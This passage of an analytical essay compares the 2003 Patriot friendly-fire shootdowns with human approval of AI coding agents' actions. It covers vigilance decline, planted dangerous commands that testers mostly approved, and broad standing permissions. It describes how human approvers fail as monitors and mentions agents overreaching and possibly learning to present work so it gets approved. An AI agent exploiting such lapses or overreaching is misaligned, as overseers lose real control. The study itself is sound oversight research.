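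Mistakes were rare relative to the number of flights, at about one for every 20,000 sorties, but they made up a large share of engagements because there were so few real targets. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown. A crew could therefore have long experience of a system that was almost always right about aircraft and still have good reason to doubt it when it classified something as a missile.

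People without this kind of automation also attacked their own side. CNA attributes 19 of the 109 US casualties in the main phase of the war to friendly fire. In one attack near Basra, two American pilots saw something orange on a group of vehicles and wondered if it was a panel marking them as friendly. They asked their controller, as a careful approver should, but the controller wrongly said that no friendly forces were near. The pilots decided that the orange objects were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier.

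### What the investigators found

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls but warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. First, the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Second, the air defence systems of the different services did not share and match their information properly, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot was largely automatic and its operators were trained to trust the software, which made sense for heavy missile attacks but not for a war with so many friendly aircraft in the sky. The task force recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

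An Army briefing from 2003, described by Government Executive, had already found that electronic identification was unreliable. It recommended running Patriot manually rather than on automatic, and not having batteries operate alone. It also found that the Army had trained tactical control officers for 12 years to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied".

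According to Hawley, the Army's own board of inquiry considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The board criticised both training built on rote drills and a "fascination with and blind faith in technology".

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory studied the shootdowns in 2004 at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre. Vane worried about what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation". The team traced this trust to the system's design. Developers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what that would involve or whether people could do it. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified objects, but the developers did not fully fix the problem and the Army did not teach crews about it. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people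 in the key positions. The team believed that by the time the war began, crews were likely to accept the system's output.

### Weighing the explanations

Faulty identification equipment is the strongest explanation for the loss of the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence concluded that a reply from the aircraft's encrypted IFF would have prevented both the misclassification and the engagement. Faulty equipment is a weaker explanation for the loss of the F/A-18, because another part of the US forces had already identified that aircraft as friendly, but the information did not reach the people who needed it.

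Poor links between units contributed to both losses. A full picture of the airspace would probably have helped the unit that shot down the Tornado recognise it as a friendly aircraft with broken equipment. But shared information helps only if the system matches it to the right object and somebody looks at it. The battalion near Karbala had information about the friendly jets and still fired.

The software was also at fault in both cases. It misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its classification criteria were too broad, and it misidentified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile because radar interference created false tracks. These errors explain why the crews saw a threat, but not why missiles were launched, since the same kind of error appeared on Alpha's display without leading to a launch.

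The rules of engagement help explain the Tornado shootdown. They let a Patriot crew fire in self-defence at anything that met the computer's criteria, so a wrong classification was almost enough to authorise firing. The British board judged the rules not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft. It also listed the Patriot crew's training among the causes, although it described them as fully trained. They had learned to recognise generic threats, but not the particular threats in Iraq or the signs of a false alarm.

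*Machine Failing* argues that the causes began with how the Army bought its software. Raytheon followed a fixed sequence of requirements, design, development and testing, so soldiers first tried the product when it was too late to change the basic design. Better crews could not have solved a problem that the developers had built in. According to the study, the false tracks behind the F/A-18 shootdown were hard to foresee, but operators and pilots knew about most of the identification problems. Hawley's team agreed that the causes lay in decisions made years earlier. The accounts are compatible because poor design increased the skill that operators needed, and the Army did not provide that skill.

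Crew competence matters more in the F/A-18 case than in the Tornado case. The crew that shot down the Tornado had few independent facts to check and were following their rules. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director needed to know what mode his batteries were in and what his order would do. Someone also needed to check the target's speed, which the crew could display by pressing a tab.

### The reprimand and hindsight

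An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. In its view, he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the missile was launched. Hawley called this an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was. The board knew that the track was false, but the director saw several radars indicate a missile and had only seconds to act. By Hawley's account, he had not intended to fire, so to stop the engagement he would first have had to realise that his order had led to a launch.

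Hawley's objection is persuasive about the time after the launch, but less so about the moments before it, when the director gave the order without examining the track. Alpha's officers did examine the track, though they had more time. It is unclear whether the director ever received the reprimand. In December 2004, a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

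### Does the record support Hawley's claim?

In his 2017 account, Hawley states without qualification that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system "de facto" fully automatic. His earlier article in Armed Forces Journal, *Not by widgets alone* (2011), says only that inadequate training combined with extensive automation can have this result.

The F/A-18 shootdown is poor evidence for either version, because automatic mode needs no approval, however good the crew is. The mode, rather than the crew's training, had made the system unsupervised that night, and the tactical director did not know it. Better training might have prevented this, but so might a display warning him that the launchers would fire as soon as they were ready.

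The Tornado case fits the claim better. The British summary does not name the battery's mode, but it says that the crew launched the missile and had time to decide. All the information they relied on came from the system that had made the mistake. If the target had been a real missile, they would have seen the same symbol and the same lack of a reply, and they would have fired. Their approval was therefore nominal for this kind of error, though they may have thought hard about it. Training was partly responsible, because the Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. But even an expert crew would have had little other information, though it could have waited.

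The crews that held their fire count against the stronger version of the claim, that training alone determined whether people or the machine decided. They belonged to the same Army, and Echo had shot down the F/A-18 only a day earlier. Its officers cannot have received much new training overnight, but their trust in the system had changed. At Alpha, the extra time seems to have made the difference.

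Much of the evidence about competence also comes from Hawley, who had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and had some interest in being proved right. But the British board independently found fault with the crew's training, and the Defense Science Board's task force finished its work in June 2004, four months before Hawley's team presented its findings. The record supports the cautious version of his claim, that poor training can leave the decision to the machine, especially when the crew has little time and no independent information.

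### What changed and what did not

Immediately after the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions still applied.

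The Army later replaced the standby method with a function called Weapon Safe, which also prevents automatic launches but requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement (Armed Forces Journal). The consent requirement corrected the flaw that had surprised the tactical director.

The Army also tested moving the decision from the two people in the van to a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, where a larger team would have a better view of the airspace. The center was modelled on the combat information centres of Navy cruisers. By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had added further oversight of firing decisions and accepted that the system was not always right. Crews trained on incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to question the computer's classifications. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a ground station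 after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of failure.

The Army did much less to make its crews more expert. Hawley found that training had not become substantially longer and that soldiers still changed jobs before they were fully proficient. His team saw the effect in 2006, when the Army tested the new coordination centre together with software meant to fix many of the problems from the war. The soldiers completed their training events without reaching the performance goals. Hawley described shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, as "still all-too-frequent" in the test. The test supports his claim better than the F/A-18 case does, because the Army had redesigned the system to give people more control and they still made the same mistakes. But it does not isolate the effect of training, because some of the problems were technical,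 such as lost network connections.

The next version of the software was tested from November 2009 to July 2010. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, concluded in *Patriot/MEADS* that "Patriot system complexity has exceeded the current operator capabilities and training", and told the Army to improve the training. Eight of the office's ten earlier recommendations were still open. One was to upgrade the test simulators to model IFF, the equipment whose failure had contributed to the loss of the Tornado in 2003. In 2017, Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for.

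## Workload: what happens over many approvals in one session

A developer working with an AI agent can face dozens or hundreds of approval prompts in a day, according to Anthropic. By comparison, US Patriot units fired in only 11 engagements during the whole invasion of Iraq. Most of the prompts are easy to answer, but their volume changes how people answer them. Attention falls during long periods of monitoring, people miss rare faults more often than common ones, each prompt interrupts other work, and saying yes becomes a habit.

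### Attention during a long watch

Research on sustained attention began with radar. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their aircraft's radar. In his laboratory version of the job, people watched a pointer move around a clock face in steps and reported the occasional double step. The sessions lasted more than two hours, and according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention high for that long.

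*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed Mackworth's experiments. Mackworth's observers detected reliably fewer signals after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about why detections fall. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal. That same year J. Mackworth and Taylor found that observers become worse at telling signals from everything else. Other researchers suggested that people temporarily stop looking.

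These explanations predict different false rejection rates. An approver might stop 84% of bad actions and 2.3% of good ones when fresh, but later catch only about 50% of bad actions. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, her false rejection rate falls to 0.1% if she now wants stronger evidence before she objects, but stays at 2.3% if she has only become worse at recognising bad actions. If she approves four in ten prompts unread and judges the rest as well as before, it falls to 1.4%. The catch rate alone does not distinguish between these causes, and *Beyond detection rate* identifies this limitation in much vigilance research. The cause matters because a break would probably help someone who has stopped reading more than someone who has become too reluctant to object.

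### Why people miss rare faults

Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, while an approval prompt stays on the screen until the user answers it. Cancer screening is more like approval in this respect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that experts examine each image for as long as they choose, but that only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer.

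People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can take their time. In an artificial baggage-screening task run by Wolfe and colleagues, searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

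One reason is that searchers stop expecting to find anything. When targets are rare, people answer "nothing there" faster and more readily, so both correct detections and false alarms fall, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains. This makes sense for someone trying to make as few mistakes as possible, because most objections would be wrong, but it is a bad policy for an approver if approving one harmful deletion does more damage than a hundred needless refusals.

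Mind wandering may also help explain why searchers miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and in 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect. The result depends on people's own reports of their thoughts, and a letter is much easier to recognise than a dangerous command.

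Attempts to stop people missing rare targets have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. Greying out an agent product's "approve" button for a few seconds would therefore probably help little. Seeded tests resemble the remedy that worked, because they make bad proposals more common, but they may not be the best use of people's time. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

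### Interruptions and habit

Unlike a baggage screener, the approver of an AI agent's actions is usually busy with other work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people working quickly and automatically do not easily switch to careful reasoning mid-task. To answer an approval prompt properly, a developer has to remember what the agent was doing and work out what the command would do, then find their place again in their own work.

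Many people also stop following the agent between prompts. One user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked in the background. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once with an agent that operates a web browser. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. In one, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a pizza order, although the basket contained only two. Another participant said it was hard to go back after missing the point when something happened.

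When nearly every prompt deserves approval, people learn to approve without reading, even when they aren't tired. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings over time. Of 16 users questioned for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The sample is small, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Software that learned a user's preferences from past approvals could therefore grant permissions that the user never considered.

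Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code; an earlier company post gave 93%. Anthropic infers that many users click through by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. The same users reject the agent's plans far more often, so they do not approve everything. An overall approval rate is little evidence of how people treat rare bad commands, so an experiment is needed to test whether they would notice a dangerous one.

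### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published a study of permission approvals in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

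The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to reconstruct the full comparison:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

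Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check also caught, but only about 5% of those it missed. The 5% figure is imprecise because it is based on only six catches, but it gives no reason to expect people to notice what the software misses.

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

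### How far the result extends

The testers were not appointed as approvers, had no responsibility for the test environment, and lost nothing if a command deleted something in it. People new to a project also have little sense of which commands are normal there, and Anthropic mentions no training in how to judge a prompt. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. The experiment is strong evidence that a prompt alone does not get people to make a real decision, but weak evidence about what a trained approver with a stake in the outcome would catch.

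Workload within the session explains only a small part of the failure. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, before they had seen many prompts. If they had kept performing at that level, they would have stopped about 17% of them overall instead of 13.6%. Most of the misses must have another cause, such as habits the testers brought with them, the low stakes or a lack of knowledge.

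Even the decline from 17% to 5% may not be due to fatigue. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the timing. People who read every prompt get through fewer of them, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have included more who had clicked quickly from the start. They may also have been doing different tasks. A less likely explanation is that the later commands were harder to recognise, since the automated check caught them just as often. A drop in attention would fit the vigilance research, and *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task progressed. To confirm that attention dropped, an experimenter would have to assign the timing at random and report how many testers were in each group.

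Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected good commands, so nobody can calculate the full measure of real approval, which is the catch rate minus the false rejection rate. If the testers rejected good commands 3% of the time, the rate at which ordinary Claude Code users reject prompts, the difference would be about 11 percentage points overall and about two points after 50 prompts, the latter being close to purely nominal approval. This estimate is rough because the 3% comes from different people doing different work.

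Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because the study supported a change to its product. Its earlier figures for auto mode are more mixed. In tests of an earlier version, the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by staff members' agents, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached.

### Studies that measured both kinds of error

Two independent experiments from 2026 recorded how often people stopped good actions as well as bad ones. In both, people performed much better than Anthropic had found.

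| Study and type of prompt | Share of prompts that were bad | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding prompts | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported | Unknown |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, every action | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% | 53.7 points |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% | 36.7 points |
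| Hossain and colleagues, prompt stating the consequence | 50% | 75.8% | 14.2% | 61.7 points |

The experiment in the second row used everyday tasks such as email and travel. Its 34 participants, none of whom worked in software, answered 18 prompts in an average of 142 seconds, about eight seconds each. They stopped some kinds of overreach much more often than others. Only 21% approved a public post that the user was travelling, but 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

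In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each. Many of the bad requests looked harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so an approver who sees only these has no reason to object. The best of the four interfaces repeated the user's original restriction and stated what the file contained. It raised the share of bad requests caught from 45% to 76%, but volunteers also rejected more legitimate requests, and the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. At 100 prompts a day, that would be 55 minutes of reading instead of 27, adding to the workload that makes approvals nominal.

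Bad requests made up 39% and 50% of the prompts in the independent studies, so the rare-target research would predict the gap between their catch rates and Anthropic's. Sessions were also short. But the studies differed in participants, tasks and dangers, so rarity may account for only part of the gap. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the dominant risk when violations are rare.

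Fewer prompts did not make people more careful in the everyday-tasks experiment. A second group saw only 10 prompts because an automated review had let the other eight actions through. Seven of the 10 were for overreaching actions. This group stopped 54% of the overreaching actions, no better than the 60% stopped by the group that answered all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so fewer prompts might still help in longer sessions. But the result suggests that cutting prompts is not enough if people cannot tell which actions go too far.

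Dissanayake and colleagues studied a slightly different task, reviewing finished work. They gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but contained a hidden defect. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so an approver's feeling of having checked properly is a poor guide to whether they did.

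Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but if the pattern holds, a failure restores scrutiny very briefly. Performance still improved over the session, from 28% of hidden defects fixed in the first half to 51% in the second. Between the halves, the programmers saw how their first three solutions had done. Practice may also have helped, but the improvement is consistent with Mackworth's finding that feedback counteracts a decline, and it shows that people do not inevitably get worse as a session goes on.

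### Too little to do

An approver can also lose track of the situation because hardly anything happens. In the email that led to the Army Research Laboratory's study of the Patriot shootdowns, General Vane described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley explains the panic as a scramble to regain situation awareness. Automation had left the operators less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to monitor, and staying alert while nothing unusual happens is hard mental work. When something did go wrong, they had to work out what was happening and then decide what to do in the seconds that remained.

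People can be bored even when they are busy. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's weak points or focus on borderline cases, where their judgement could make a difference.

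AI agents are moving their users from the first kind of workload towards the second. In auto mode, Claude Code prompts the user mostly after its actions have been blocked repeatedly, which may be hours into a task. Bad actions should be more common among these prompts than among the hundreds they replace, and the rare-target research suggests that bad actions are easier to catch when they are more common. But a user who has been away from the task must reconstruct what the agent has done before deciding, much as a Patriot crew had to. Unlike the crew, the user can usually take as long as they need, because the agent waits for an answer.

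## Familiarity: what happens over months of use

Someone who has approved an agent's actions for six months has more experience than a new approver, but "experience" covers several different things. Familiarity with the tool means knowing the agent's usual behavior and settings. Field knowledge means understanding the work the agent does, such as accounting or database administration. Error-catching skill means being able to tell the agent's bad proposals from its good ones.

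These can move in opposite directions. A developer who lets an agent write all her Python for a year gets to know the agent better, and may forget some Python. Field knowledge can also be high where familiarity is low. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes an accountant who has never used Python but tells the agent exactly which rules a script must enforce, and spots the case it mishandles at the end of the month. Error-catching skill can improve while field knowledge hardly changes. The programmers who fixed more hidden defects in the second half of Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment can't have learned much more about programming since the first half.

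### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

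Anthropic thinks new users seldom interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. But the figures could also mean that many experienced users have stopped supervising and interrupt mostly for other reasons.

Only some interruptions are corrections. Anthropic had its Claude model sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user was correcting the agent or supplying missing technical context. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

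The interruption rate per turn also depends on how much the agent does in a turn. If experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions as new users' turns, an experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns interrupts slightly less often per action than a new user who interrupts 5%.

The two groups may also have differed from the start. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may always have preferred to work without prompts. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default at the time pushed new users towards approving each action.

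Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that the agent needed less correction, but it doesn't show whether staff would have noticed a harmful action the agent took while completing a task successfully.

### What data would settle the question

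It would help to know how often people interrupt sessions they auto-approve. The 9% is an average over all experienced users' sessions, including those in which they still approved actions one by one. If most interruptions came from those sessions, the auto-approved ones might be almost unwatched. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show whether they changed or the less cautious users used the agent more.

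The timing of interruptions matters too. A user who stops the agent ten seconds after it deletes a database was watching, but acted too late to prevent the loss of data.

The clearest test would be to plant bad actions in the agent's work for people who have had 50 sessions and people who have had 750, with everyone working in their usual mode. If the experienced users stopped as many bad actions in time as the new ones, without more false rejections, Anthropic's explanation would be right. If they stopped hardly any, their interruptions would not make up for the approvals they had given up.

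### Permissions that stay in force

A saved rule can last for months, whereas auto-approving a session applies only to that session. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow almost as much, such as permission to run any Python program. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, so somewhere between 24% and 48% of users had given the agent standing permission to do nearly anything.

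A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which switches off almost all prompts. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, including people who did so only once.

These figures do not prove that users' trust was growing. A rule stays in force until someone removes it, so the share of users with one can rise even if nobody becomes more trusting. A user who saved a rule out of annoyance has the same permissions months later as one who thought about it carefully. Claude Code ignores the broadest rules in auto mode, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

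Some users become more careful when they can see an agent's mistakes. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* describes an experiment in which a simulated assistant asked people for access to their data. About 95% of participants allowed automatic sharing at least once. When the assistant asked for data it did not need, the proportion who chose "share always" fell from roughly 83% to 74%, so most people still gave it permanent permission.

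### How a good record builds trust

Trusting a reliable tool more is reasonable up to a point. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, which combines interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, familiarity with the agent was one factor in decisions about permissions, and trust affected how closely practitioners checked its work.

But a good record is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. Suppose a developer has watched an agent take 3,000 actions, 100 a day for a month, and has seen no harm. If the agent's true rate of harmful actions were one in 1,000, there would still be a 5% chance of a record this clean. So the developer cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the agent will take a harmful action every ten days on average.

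The calculation also holds only if the developer noticed every harmful action. A developer who misses some sees too clean a record, trusts the agent more and checks less, which makes further misses more likely. The record is also poor evidence of how the agent will handle a different kind of work, such as changing a live database when the 3,000 actions were edits to a web page.

### How disuse erodes skill

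Too much trust stops people from checking, but even someone who checks needs the skill to recognise a mistake. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied the control of industrial processes, explained in *Ironies of Automation* how automation can erode that skill. She drew on examples from chemical plants and aircraft cockpits.

Designers typically automate the routine work and leave a person to take over when something unusual happens. Bainbridge pointed out that this removes the practice the person needs. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few adjustments. After a long period of only monitoring, the same operator may overshoot, and then can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustment was wrong. People usually have to take over because something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, even though their skill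 has declined from lack of practice.

Knowledge fades as well, since people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge argued that an understanding of how a process behaves develops only when people use it and see the results. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

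Smooth manual control matters little for approval, because an approver usually has to refuse an action rather than take over the work. But recognizing which actions to refuse takes knowledge. A developer who used to write backup commands may notice that a proposed one will overwrite last night's copy. Someone who has only approved such commands gets little feedback on those decisions until a backup fails.

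### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work to an agent get less practice at looking for evidence, doubting results and working through problems, so they get worse at the skills that oversight requires. Beginners may never learn these skills. Experts are also at risk, especially just outside their speciality, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

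The paper adds that poor oversight could make agents harder to oversee. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training may favour agents that present their work that way, and users will have even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential loop and do not claim to have observed it in a deployed agent.

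They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user must follow as they happen. This shows that the new task is harder, but not that people cannot learn it. Whether oversight damages people's skills has to be measured, and there are far fewer measurements than one would expect from the slogan.

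### Has anyone measured the loss?

The best measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel and AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in a smaller share of patients afterwards.

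Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Each of the 13 doctors worked without the AI system, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Polish study, experienced doctors | Norwegian trial, experienced doctors | Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors |
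|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Detection without AI, before exposure | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection without AI, after exposure | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means detection became less likely. The odds ratio adjusts for differences between patients, and with that adjustment the inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement almost disappears.

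Neither study settles whether doctors lose skill by using AI. The Polish one had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain the drop. The Norwegian study's confidence intervals include a moderate loss, and three of its inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The AI system also did not improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection while they used it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

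Learning with an AI system may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with one did better in later colonoscopies than doctors trained conventionally, though the study included only six doctors. In programming, by contrast, *Let the Agent Do It?* cites work by Balepur and colleagues in which students who used coding agents did better on their initial tasks but understood the code less well. These students may have failed to gain a skill rather than lost one they already had.

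Much of the other evidence is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who find supervising coding agents stultifying or feel distant from the code they review. These reports are good evidence of boredom and detachment, but weaker evidence of lost skill, because people are poor judges of their own skill. They also cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. This suggests that the writers were less engaged at the time, but not that they had lost an ability.

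None of these studies measured whether people catch fewer of an agent's errors after months of overseeing it. The colonoscopy studies come closest, but they tested how well doctors performed colonoscopies without the AI system, not how well they noticed its mistakes. Bainbridge's argument makes it plausible that people get worse at catching errors, and the Polish result is a reason to test whether they do.

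### Patriot between the wars

The US Army's experience with Patriot covers a much longer period. When the Army introduced the system in 1984, its guidance to units was not to use automatic mode. Crews first used that mode in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down.

Hawley writes that the Army came out of the war "very full of itself" about Patriot. By his account, this self-congratulation led to complacency, and then to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. He deliberately leaves aside how well Patriot actually performed against the Scuds, because his argument depends only on the Army's belief that Patriot had succeeded.

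The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Some operational tests before 2003 produced the same kinds of incidents that later occurred in the war, but the Army did not act on them. After the shootdowns, Hawley gave the head of the Army's inquiry the warning paper he had written in 1992. A technical specialist on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

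In this case, trust and skill changed more across the organisation than within individuals. Soldiers change jobs often, so probably few of the operators in 2003 had worked the same consoles in 1991. They inherited the Army's confidence in the system without the experience that might have tempered it, like the later generations of plant operators Bainbridge described. That confidence also came from a different task, shooting at Scuds, which had shown little about how well the computer could tell missiles from friendly aircraft in a crowded sky.

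Hawley's account of the sequence is credible, but it does not prove that complacency caused the cuts in training. The Army may have had other reasons, and Hawley also blames its routine practice of moving soldiers between jobs. The Army's 2003 briefing found that officers had lost some of their skill at keeping track of aircraft, which independently supports the claim that skills fade with disuse.

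### What field knowledge adds

If using an agent erodes people's knowledge of their field, it matters how much that knowledge contributes to good results. Anthropic examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude used the transcripts to rate each user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. Because the rating covered only the task at hand, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counted as a beginner.

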